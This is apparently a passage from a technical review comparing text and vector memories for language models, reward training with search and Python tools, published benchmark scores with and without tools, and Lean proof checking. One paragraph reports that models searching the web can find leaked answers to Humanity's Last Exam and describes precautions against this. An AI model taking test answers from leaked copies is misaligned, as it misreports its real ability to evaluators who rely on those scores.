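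The vectors preserved some kinds of information better than others. On questions about books and films that began with "why" or "how", Memorilla did better than a system that retrieved 50 passages. It did worse than that system on questions that began with "who" or "which". A passage can contain the exact name needed to answer a question, while a few vectors that summarise a whole book may lose it.

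### A text memory with the same training

*ElasticMem* by Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) includes the control that the game experiment lacked. They trained both text and vector memories with GRPO, using the same examples, source information, number of retrieved memories and number of updates. They tested both on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, and ALFWorld, in which an agent carries out household tasks in a simulated home.

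In the vector design, the model first produces one token, and its hidden state at that token is the query. Software picks the memories closest to the query, and a small network sets how many vectors each one contributes, from none to 20. A learned projection then converts those vectors into a form the model can take as input.

| Memory | Training | LoCoMo | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Correct answers | 59.9% | 38.0% |
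| Text | Rewards | 65.0% | 42.0% |
| Text, with more trainable parameters | Rewards | 68.2% | 44.9% |
| Vectors, without the learned projection | Rewards | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| Vectors, with the learned projection | Rewards | 84.1% | 52.9% |

This is the strongest evidence for vectors in these studies, because the text memory also had reward training and still did worse. The full vector design beat the best text version by 15.9 points on LoCoMo and 8.0 on ALFWorld, but without the projection it led by only 5.7 and 1.1. This suggests that much of the benefit came from training a better connection between the memory and the model, which is harder when the memory returns fixed words.

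Feng and colleagues did not exactly match the number of trainable parameters in the text and vector versions, and only the vector version could vary how much space it gave each memory. A model with text memory could learn to do something similar by quoting one sentence from one record and a paragraph from another.

### Information that the model cannot use directly

A vector can contain a fact without the language model being able to use it. NextMem (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compresses a passage into 15 vectors and can decode them back into text. The researchers gave a language model the passages in three forms (the original text, the decoded text and the vectors) and asked it questions about them.

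| Test | Original text | Text decoded from vectors | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 93.5% | 80.7% | 51.8% |
| SQuAD | 93.4% | 75.7% | 32.2% |
| LoCoMo | 69.9% | 54.1% | 28.7% |
| LongMemEval | 69.7% | 54.0% | 19.7% |

Decoding the vectors raised accuracy by at least 25 points on every test, although it added no information about the passage. The vectors must therefore have contained many facts that the model failed to use directly. Training had optimised them to reconstruct the text, not to answer questions. An older system, ICAE, scored 85.7% on HotpotQA directly from its vectors, but it used 128 vectors for passages that came in chunks of 128 tokens, which saves little or no space.

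In NextMem's tests, the original text scored highest in every comparison, and text decoded from the vectors scored 13 to 18 points lower. Memorilla and ElasticMem, whose memories were trained on the test tasks, did better than text on some tests. NextMem is closer to a general-purpose memory, which has to preserve a passage before the questions are known.

### Legibility and compactness

A person can read a text memory, correct a date in it, check where an entry came from and give the memory to a different model. The vector-query database of Feldman and colleagues keeps most of these advantages because its replies are text and each entry links to a source document. Deleting entries removed facts about fictional authors without retraining, as in the earlier design.

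The query is no longer readable, so nobody can check what the model was searching for. When the model had to name the director of *The Photo*, the database returned a cinematographer and then a photographic magazine. These results show that the search had focused on the word "photo". Searches that returned the wrong text were the most common kind of failure, accounting for 32 of the 45 errors in a sample of 100 PopQA questions.

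Memories that return vectors are even harder to inspect. NextMem's decoder helps, but its reconstructions contain errors, and a single wrong name or number can matter in an audit. Fallahpour and colleagues warn that stored vectors can still encode sensitive information about users, so a memory that people can't read isn't necessarily private.

Text is also easy to transfer between models, whereas a vector usually has meaning only for the network that learned to produce or read it. Feldman and colleagues use one model's hidden states as the keys in their database, and they leave open how to update the keys after fine-tuning that model. Memorilla's document vectors don't depend on the language model that reads them, but each new language model may need its own trained memory module. Its tests used only encoders and language models from the Qwen family.

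Vectors shorten the model's input but take more disk space than text. Memorilla stores each document as 2,560 numbers, or about 5 kilobytes, while a 250-token document takes roughly 1 kilobyte as text. NextMem's 15 vectors take about 35 kilobytes even after compression to 4 bits per number, compared with about half a kilobyte for a 128-token passage as text. The shorter input still matters because reading a long text takes far more computation than storing it. With 512 documents, Memorilla answered in 0.74 seconds, while the same model took 19.9 seconds to read everything as text. Retrieving only a few passages as text would also have avoided most of that delay.

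Adding vectors doesn't always recover what compression loses. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the 32-billion-parameter agent did best with four vectors per record and got worse with more. Training Memorilla with 128 vectors instead of 16 raised its score by less than a point on four of eight benchmarks and lowered it on two others.

### Designs that use both

Most of these systems combine discrete choices with vectors, and several also keep the text.

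| Design | How it selects memories | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Vector-query model of Feldman and colleagues | The model issues a marker, and its hidden state picks one entry | Text |
| Computer-use agent of Wu and colleagues | Software picks the ten closest records | Eight vectors per record |
| Memorilla in text games | A soft read of all past turns | Eight vectors and the text history |
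| ElasticMem | The model's hidden state picks the closest memories | Up to 20 vectors per memory |

Only Memorilla reads its whole store softly. Fallahpour and colleagues compared it with a version that has almost the same number of parameters but picks the 16 documents closest to the question. On questions about users' preferences, the soft read scored 44.0% and the hard selection 33.9%. However, the hard version used a fixed similarity measure, while the soft one learned where to attend, so the result doesn't show how well hard selection would work if it were trained, as it is in ElasticMem.

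No study here changes only the form of the memory. An experiment that did so would give a text memory and a vector memory the same source material, trained search and number of trainable parameters, and would reward both for success on the same tasks. It would also compare them under two limits, first with equal space in the model's input and then with equal computation, because vectors have an advantage under the first limit that may disappear under the second.

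Combining text and vectors has helped in some cases. Feldman and colleagues gave their largest vector-query model four Wikipedia passages as text, which raised its TriviaQA score from 36.9% to 48.8% and its SimpleQA score from 21.7% to 27.8%. Wu and colleagues stored successful experiences as vectors and added written lessons from failed ones. The 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 35.7% to 54.8% on the course website Coursera but fell from 31.1% to 20.0% on recipe searches.

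## Language models trained to run programs and searches

A language model may score higher after training with a search engine because it can now search, because it has learned to search well, or because the training improved it in other ways. To separate these effects, researchers need to test the model with and without the tool, both before and after training, but few experiments report all four scores. The effect of having the tool is the difference it makes before training. If that difference grows during training, the model has learned to use the tool better. If the score without the tool also rises, part of the improvement doesn't depend on the tool.

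### Reward training when the commands are text

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine over Wikipedia. One attempt runs as follows:

1. The model writes some reasoning and then a query between two markers.
2. Software pauses the model, runs the query and adds the three best passages to the text.
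3. The model continues from the longer text. It either searches again or writes its answer.
4. Software compares the answer with the correct one. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

The model gets no examples of good queries, so it learns only from the reward at the end. Some researchers add other terms to the reward. For example, *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes a penalty for attempts in which every program fails to run.

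GRPO, the relative of REINFORCE that several of these studies use, compares attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward R has the advantage

A = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the model's tokens more likely in the correct attempts and less likely in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. Zaremba and Sutskever trained a second network to predict the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group mean. Jin and colleagues used PPO by default, which still trains a second network. In their experiments, models learned more slowly with PPO than with GRPO, but training was more stable.

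The text of an attempt contains tokens from both the model and the search engine. Its probability is the product of the model's token probabilities and the probabilities of the search results. Only the model's token probabilities depend directly on its parameters, so the gradient that REINFORCE needs is

∇ log p(text) = Σ mₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 1 if the model wrote token yₜ and 0 if the search engine returned it. The mask therefore follows from the learning rule. Without it, a correct answer would make the model more likely to write the retrieved passages itself, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that this trains the model on text it did not control. The model still reads the passages when it chooses its next tokens.

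The 7-billion-parameter model of Jin and colleagues answered an average of 43.1% of questions correctly across seven test sets with the mask, and 34.3% without it. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), the mask helped a 3-billion-parameter Llama model less, raising its score from 34.5% to 36.1%. The mask also makes training with a Python interpreter much less likely to collapse, according to *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*.

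Training a model with a real interface can be expensive. *ZeroSearch* puts the cost of about 64,000 Google searches in one 12-hour training run at $587. It replaces Google with a language model that simulates a search engine, and the smaller versions of that model cost $18 to $35 in computing time.

### Why pretraining helps with exploration

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, because all the advantages are zero. If 1% of attempts succeed, 92% of groups of eight contain no success. An untrained network would almost never write a useful ten-token call by chance, but if pretraining has raised the probability of each correct token to 90%, the model writes the whole call in 35% of attempts.

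Even a model not trained to follow instructions can start well above chance. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a base version of Qwen2.5 a Python interpreter and rewarded it for correct answers and valid tool calls. Its score for following the required format rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and its average number of turns with the tool from 1.6 to 4. A version that already followed instructions started with a higher format score, but the base version caught up after about 15 training steps.

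Pretraining can also leave a model with habits that discourage tool use. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to two Qwen3 models already good at long written reasoning. On difficult mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.07 Python calls per attempt and the 30-billion-parameter model made almost none, so there was little tool use for rewards to reinforce.

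Cheng and colleagues therefore first trained the models to imitate tool-using solutions from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The larger of the trained models eventually collapsed when reward training followed one epoch of imitation (one pass through the examples) or 16 epochs, but not when it followed eight. After one epoch, it often called Python but gained little from it. The researchers think that after 16 epochs it had begun to copy incidental features of its teacher. Dietz and Klakow had similarly used a few traces to get a small network to produce useful commands, which rewards could then reinforce.

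### A Python interpreter and 10,000 mathematics problems

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems, with a variant of GRPO and eight attempts per problem. They tested it on two years of the AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems, and on Omni-MATH-512, the 512 hardest problems in a larger collection that software could grade reliably. Each answer could have up to 16,384 tokens. The table gives pass@k first for the trained model with Python, then for the text-only model.

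| Attempts (k) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% / 63.3% | 68.4% / 51.8% | 51.3% / 35.9% |
| 8 | 88.3% / 80.5% | 87.9% / 72.6% | 68.7% / 51.5% |
| 256 | 96.7% / 90.0% | 96.7% / 86.7% | 82.0% / 68.4% |

On Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python solved slightly more problems in eight attempts than the text-only model did in 256. When both had 256 attempts, the model with Python solved about 79 problems that the text-only model missed (15.4% of the benchmark) and missed about nine that the text-only model solved (1.8%). The differences on AIME at 256 attempts were only two and three problems.

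Lin and Xu also tested whether Python helped only with calculation. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how easily a standard algorithm could solve each problem. The gap between results with and without Python was largest for the most algorithmic problems, but it was still about 9 points at 256 attempts for the least algorithmic ones. On those problems, the model being tested sometimes used Python to explore. In one example, it found √3 as a candidate answer, computed the roots of several polynomials to test it, and then looked for a proof.

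These results don't isolate the effect of Python. Lin and Xu trained a text-only model with rewards, but their pass@k comparison appears to use the original Qwen3-8B instead, since they label the tool model "RL trained" and the text model only "Qwen3-8B". If so, the model with Python also benefited from training on 10,000 problems. The 9-point gain on the least computational problems is especially hard to attribute to Python, because general training in mathematics could have produced it. The comparison also lacks the original model with Python, which would show how much of the gain came from access to Python without training.

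The text-only baseline's lack of training probably matters more at one attempt than at 256. Lin and Xu cite earlier work in which reward training made text-only models more accurate on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when k, the number of attempts, was large. The original Qwen3-8B could therefore be the stronger text-only baseline at 256 attempts. But the tool model may have learned during training to finish within the token limit, while some of the original model's answers may have been cut off. Pass@k results for the trained text-only model would help show which baseline is stronger.

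Lin and Xu also found that using a tool more doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. They first added a bonus for early Python calls to the reward, but this made training unstable. When all eight attempts at a problem are correct, subtracting the group mean cancels the reward for correctness and leaves only differences in the bonus. About half of the correct attempts then have a negative advantage because they called Python later than average. Adding a small, capped bonus directly to the advantage avoided this problem. The first call moved from about the 4,000th token to the 1,000th, and the number of rounds of code rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per problem. Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change significantly.

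### The effect of the tool before and after training

Cheng and colleagues report the scores that Lin and Xu's comparison lacks. The table shows accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of competition-level mathematics problems.

| Model and training | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, original | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| 4 billion, after imitation and rewards | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| 30 billion parameters, original | 66.0% | 58.0% |
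| 30 billion, after imitation and rewards | 71.0% | 82.5% |

Before training, offering Python lowered the scores even though the models hardly used it. After training, it raised them by 12.8 points for the smaller model and 11.5 for the larger one. The tool's effect therefore improved by 16.8 and 19.5 points, while the scores without Python rose by only 4.2 and 5.0. In this experiment, most of the improvement came from learning to use the tool. But Cheng and colleagues did not train a comparable model on text alone, which might have scored higher without Python than theirs did.

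Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, included that control and got a quite different result. Their tool enlarges part of an image. They trained two vision-language models on about 15,000 image questions, rewarding only correct answers, and tested them on six benchmarks.

| Model | Original, without / with tool | Trained with the tool, tested without it | Trained and tested without the tool |
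|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 48.4% / 42.2% | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% / 61.2% | 68.1% | 67.8% |

Models that never used the tool during training did just as well without it as those that practised with it. The models therefore mostly learned to do the task better in general. Ma and colleagues attribute 30% of the total change in Qwen2.5-VL and 22% in Qwen3-VL to the tool. These figures measure the size of the change, not its direction. Qwen3-VL already had experience with the tool, and its accuracy improved faster without the tool than with it, so the tool's advantage shrank.

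Ma and colleagues also counted the questions each model got right only with the tool and those it got right only without it. Training steadily reduced the harm from having the tool, but the gains from having it levelled off or declined. Using the tool became little more effective on the questions that remained too hard without it. Ma and colleagues examined persistent failures of the trained Qwen2.5-VL and judged that it should have used the tool in 82 of 100 cases where it hadn't. In 99 cases where it had used the tool, it enlarged the wrong area 52 times, and 37 times it found enough evidence but still answered incorrectly.

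The difference between the two studies may come partly from the tools. Python can run a search that would be far too long for the model to write out, while zooming only adds detail to an image already in the model's input. The models, tasks and training methods also differ, so this explanation is tentative.

Jin and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison for search engines. The table shows averages of their scores for the instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. In the second row, software searches once using the question as the query, so the model doesn't write one.

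| Condition | Three sets of simpler questions | Four sets that combine several facts |
|---|---|---|
| No search, no reward training | 22.7% | 14.6% |
| One automatic search, no reward training | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Reward training without search | 33.5% | 22.4% |
| Reward training with search | 46.7% | 32.5% |

For the simpler questions, automatic search provided most of the benefit, and reward training with search added only 2.5 points. For questions that combine several facts, reward training added 12.5 points with search and 7.8 without it. When the untrained model wrote its own queries, it averaged 20.6% or 23.9% over all seven question sets, depending on the prompting method, below the 30.4% from automatic search. Controlling the search engine therefore helped mainly after training, especially when the model had to combine facts.

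Access to a tool can sometimes also replace reward training. In *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025), ordinary models that had a brief learning phase and could run code did better on a range of tasks than models that had undergone expensive reward training in written reasoning.

### Varying the number of attempts and searches

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave the same search tool to three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained to imitate 200 example solutions, and one trained with rewards on the same 200 questions. They varied the number of attempts and the number of search rounds allowed in each attempt.

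Their main test has 100 questions that require chained searches. For example, a model has to find the name of a film's director before it can search for that person's nationality. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the relevant facts, and each search returns the best match. The table gives the percentage of questions solved.

| Model | 64 attempts, no search | 64 attempts, one round | One attempt, five rounds | 64 attempts, five rounds |
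|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3% | 67% | 36.3% | 77% |
| Trained by imitation | 20% | 54% | 27.4% | 73% |
| Trained by rewards | 9% | 71% | 33.5% | 81% |

The search tool raised the original model's score from 3% to 77% with 64 attempts. Reward training added another 4 points but slightly lowered the score on a single attempt. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the model could do rather than making it more reliable.

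The counts behind that conclusion are small. The reward-trained model solved five questions that the original didn't and missed one that the original solved. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of 14/64, or about 22% (exact sign test). The reward-trained model also solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model didn't and missed one that it solved, a split with a probability of about 2%. This is better evidence, though it is one of several comparisons. The imitation-trained model solved three questions that the original didn't and missed seven that the original solved. That split has a probability of about 34%, so it is also uncertain whether imitation reduced the model's capabilities.

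Other results suggest that changes of this size can occur by chance. On 100 mathematics problems with no tool, the reward-trained model solved three that the original model missed, and missed three that the original solved. Its score on chained searches also rose from 78% to 81% in the last 150 training steps, although the average reward was not trending upward. A question that the original model solves in 1% of attempts has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 64 attempts, so the model may appear unable to solve it when it can.

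Zhai and colleagues describe the expansion as specific to chained searches. But after reward training, the model also gained five questions and lost one among those that need two independent searches, such as comparisons of two people. Across both kinds, it gained ten questions and lost two. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This suggests a small general benefit more than an effect specific to chained searches. The chained questions may also be easier than they look, because the original model solved 67% of them with only one round of search.

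Reward training and imitation used the same training questions, but reward training used far more computation, taking about 55 hours compared with about 12 minutes for imitation. The example solutions used for imitation also followed a fixed template, which may have made the model's searches too uniform. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitation-trained model produced an average of 15 different sequences of queries, compared with 40 for the original model and 46 for the reward-trained model. Extra attempts help less when they are nearly the same. The result is therefore evidence against this kind of imitation, but not against imitation in general. Cheng and colleagues used imitation successfully to prepare their models for reward training.

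Zhai and colleagues explain the gain as "reweighting", meaning that rewards made some of the original model's strategies more likely. If that is right, the original model could probably solve the extra questions too, given enough attempts. The gain would then be a capability extension only under a limit of 64 attempts.

### Transfer to new subjects and tools

Search skills carried over to similar questions. Jin and colleagues trained on two question sets, and their instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model also beat automatic search on all five other sets. The largest gain, from 23.5% to 41.4%, was on questions that combine facts from several articles. All seven tests used the same search engine and copy of Wikipedia, so the model did not have to adapt to a new interface.

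Other experiments tested whether skill with Python transfers from mathematics to other subjects. The table gives results for two models that learned to use Python only on mathematics problems. Chen, Yang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model, and Cheng and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter one.

| Model and test | Original, without Python | Trained, with Python |
|---|---|---|
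| 7 billion, WebInstruct (several subjects) | 60.4% | 73.6% |
| 7 billion, GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.4% | 35.6% |
| 30 billion, FrontierScience | 44.9% | 53.0% |
| 30 billion, LiveCodeBench (programming) | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The original 7-billion-parameter model did worse with Python than without it, scoring 52.3% on WebInstruct and 28.5% on GPQA, so training made the combination of model and Python more useful. But neither group compared its models on these subjects with models trained on mathematics in text alone. Some of the gain probably came from better general reasoning, since Chen, Yang and colleagues report 80.8% on philosophy questions, where Python should rarely help much.

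General skill at calling tools evidently transfers less well than skill with one familiar tool. In *TInR*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model, first by imitation and then with rewards, to memorise the documentation of thousands of tools and call them from memory. Its calls were exactly right for 74.1% of requests involving tools from training, 57.2% involving unseen tools in the same datasets, and 26.0% in a new dataset, where it chose the right tools for only 35.8% of requests. The new dataset may be harder in itself, because a reward-trained model that looked up the documentation also did worse there, falling from 61.1% on familiar tools to 16.6%.

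### Performance without the tool

Training with a tool can make a model worse at working without it. When Cheng and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model to imitate only solutions that used Python, its accuracy on BeyondAIME without Python fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It still wrote programs, invented their outputs and ran out of tokens before finishing 44% of its answers. Mixing ordinary written solutions into the training data raised accuracy to 49.0% and reduced the share of unfinished answers to 19%.

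After reward training, the final model scored 58.5% without Python, higher than the original model. On AIME 2025, however, the smaller model did not fully recover, scoring 79.2% without Python compared with 82.5% before training. The larger model improved slightly, from 88.8% to 89.2%.

Zhai and colleagues also tested their models without search. On questions that compare two people or things, the original model was right on 1.5% of single attempts, the reward-trained model on 8.3% and the imitation-trained model on 26.7%. The trained models may have learned to give a short answer when they couldn't search, since 200 training questions are unlikely to have taught them the facts they needed. Guessing often works when a question offers only two options. Chained questions are harder to guess, and the reward-trained model solved only 9% of them in 64 attempts without search, compared with 81%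 with search.

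## Current AI systems measured with and without tools

Companies that release language models sometimes publish a model's scores on the same benchmark with and without tools. The difference measures how much tool access adds to a trained model, but not how much of that gain comes from learning to use tools in training.

### Published pairs of scores

Two of the three pairs of scores below are from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of expert knowledge. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's scores. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* reproduces the scores DeepSeek published for its own model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the third pair, which is from GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks involving real PDF documents.

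| Model | Benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Tools allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Humanity's Last Exam | 56.8% | 64.7% | Web search, fetching web pages, running code, calling tools from code |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7% | 60.0% | Not specified |
| Claude Fable 5 | GDP.pdf | 72.7% | 87.6% | Python |

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about one percentage point, and chance can't explain either gain. Tools helped DeepSeek's model more, shrinking its deficit to Mythos Preview from 14.1 points to 4.7. One possible reason is that a model that knows fewer facts should gain more from a search engine, but this is only a guess because the two companies may have allowed different tools.

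On GDP.pdf, Fable 5 scored only 29.8% at first, and an internal harness raised this to 72.7% without Python. A harness is the software around a model that determines which tools it can use, what it can remember between requests and how it handles long inputs. If the run with Python, which scored 87.6%, used the same harness, then the harness added 42.9 points and Python another 14.9. Comparing 29.8% with 87.6% would therefore make Python's effect look nearly four times as large as it was.

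Scores for the same model with and without tools are harder to find for newer models. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, but it gives neither model's score without tools. Astra with tools did about as well as Mythos Preview without them, but these figures don't show whether Astra knew less to begin with or gained less from its tools.

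### Leaked answers, unequal budgets and lost habits

A model with a search engine can find the test's answers online. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, along with papers and blogs that discuss it. Anthropic blocked known sources of this kind for Mythos Preview, had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript, and marked wrong any answer that Mythos Preview had confirmably taken from such a source. These precautions can still miss an unfamiliar copy. If search turned up published answers to 50 questions that Mythos Preview would otherwise have missed, they would account for 2 of the 7.9 points it gained with tools.

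The two runs may also have used very different amounts of computation. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to 3 million tokens per question, and software condensed its context every 50,000 tokens. The notes describe the other run only as "reasoning only" and don't give a token limit. LLM Reference lists another run with the same kinds of tools and a limit of 1 million tokens, so limits can differ even between runs with tools. A capability extension requires the same limit with and without the interface, which can't be confirmed for any of these pairs.

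The score without tools can also be misleadingly low, because training a model with a tool can make it perform worse without the tool, as happened to the small model of Cheng and colleagues. This effect may account for some of the difference between a model's published scores with and without tools, but only the company could find out, by training a comparable model without tools.

### The two setups for ARC-AGI-3

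In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 70.3% with another (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with human testers, not just on the share of games solved.

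ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, explained the two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its report on tests of an earlier model. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, but not the reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue from a shorter version.

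Both changes affect the model's memory, and neither gives it a search engine or a program interpreter, so the 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 does not measure tool use in the usual sense. The notes in the standard harness are a small text memory, so even the lower score comes from a network with an interface.

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives each run's score and its total cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

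| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The effort level changed scores by up to 45 points with the standard harness and by about 3 points with the adapter. This is probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again before every move, and more effort helps it do so. With the adapter, it can work out the rules once and keep using them. The adapter was also cheaper at every effort level.

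OpenAI had found the same problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded all private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI does not give a separate score for each change.

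OpenAI also trains its models with retained reasoning, so the official harness removed something the network had learned to depend on. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder. By September, ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of score.

Results for other companies' models show how much the choice matters for a ranking.

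| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

Faisal puts Fable 5.2 at 81.2% on the standard harness, whereas Mowshowitz gave 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Both figures are higher than GPT-6.2's standard score, though GPT-6.2 leads with the adapter. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the harness. It is probably an adapter score, because the same list's score for Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapter result. But the list gives GPT-5.6 its standard score of 7.78%, so comparing that with the 100% for GPT-6.2 compares two harnesses as well as two models.

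### Code and files in the same games

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets the model execute code. For a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program for navigation, then added programs for combat and moving patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what happened in the game. ARC Prize gives no score for these runs. It treats them as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

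Competitors with much less computing power have relied heavily on such tools. The company Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize with a small open model that played by writing and running Python, according to ARC Prize. It later won the ARC-AGI-3 competition itself with a score of 72.56%. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers with a system that stores everything the model has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. This resembles the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, which keep a long prompt in an interpreter and read it in pieces.

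Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that uses files as long-term memory. Each agent tests a guess about a game's rules with a short batch of actions. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, which remain available after its context fills up. The network's weights were not trained on the test games. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. Frieder credits many design and training choices, including reinforcement learning on earlier runs, so the score can't be attributed to the files alone.

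### What a proof checker returns

Zaremba and Sutskever's 2015 list of interfaces included theorem verifiers. A current example is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, and Lean accepts the proof if every step follows. Otherwise, Lean returns an error message that locates the failed step, and it can list what remains to be proved and which facts are available at that point.

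Suppose a model has to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. Lean defines addition by two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1. An exchange might run as follows:

1. The model writes that the two sides are equal by definition. Lean returns an error, because neither rule applies to 0 + n while n is unknown.
2. The model tries induction. Lean returns two goals. One is 0 + 0 = 0. The other is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, with 0 + k = k as an available fact.
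3. The model proves the first goal with the first rule. For the second goal, it uses the second rule to turn 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1, and the available fact turns that into k + 1.
4. Lean reports that no goals remain.

The checker guided the search here, because its first reply ruled out one approach and its second broke the problem into smaller ones. A model can also write a whole proof without help and use the checker only to certify it. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. The model needs about a million attempts on average if Lean checks only complete proofs, but only about 40 attempts at single steps if Lean checks each step as the model writes it. Checking each step helps less in real searches, because Lean also accepts valid steps that don't lead to a proof.

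Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For instance, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers makes 2 − 3 equal to 0, so a careless translation can produce a theorem that is true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic. Someone still has to read the statement, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof.

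### Mathematical and software proofs in late 2026

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science, held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis on October 26, 2026. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

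Lean verified OpenAI's result, which is valuable because many specialists would have doubted the claim. This does not show that Lean helped find the algorithm, since a finished proof passes the same check whether or not Lean was used in the search. The case therefore supports the claim that an interface makes results more reliable, but leaves open whether Lean made the network better at discovery.

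The software proofs by Anthropic and its partner Theorem depended more directly on a checker, because the goal was to produce checkable proofs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows only that single-threaded test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years, but that proof covered much more of the program's behaviour.

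The checker certified all 123 results and probably also guided the work. Claude first had to patch bugs in some of the libraries. A false property has no proof, so an attempt that keeps failing can point to the faulty line of code. But the number of finished proofs doesn't show how often this happened, or how many bugs Claude found just by reading the code.

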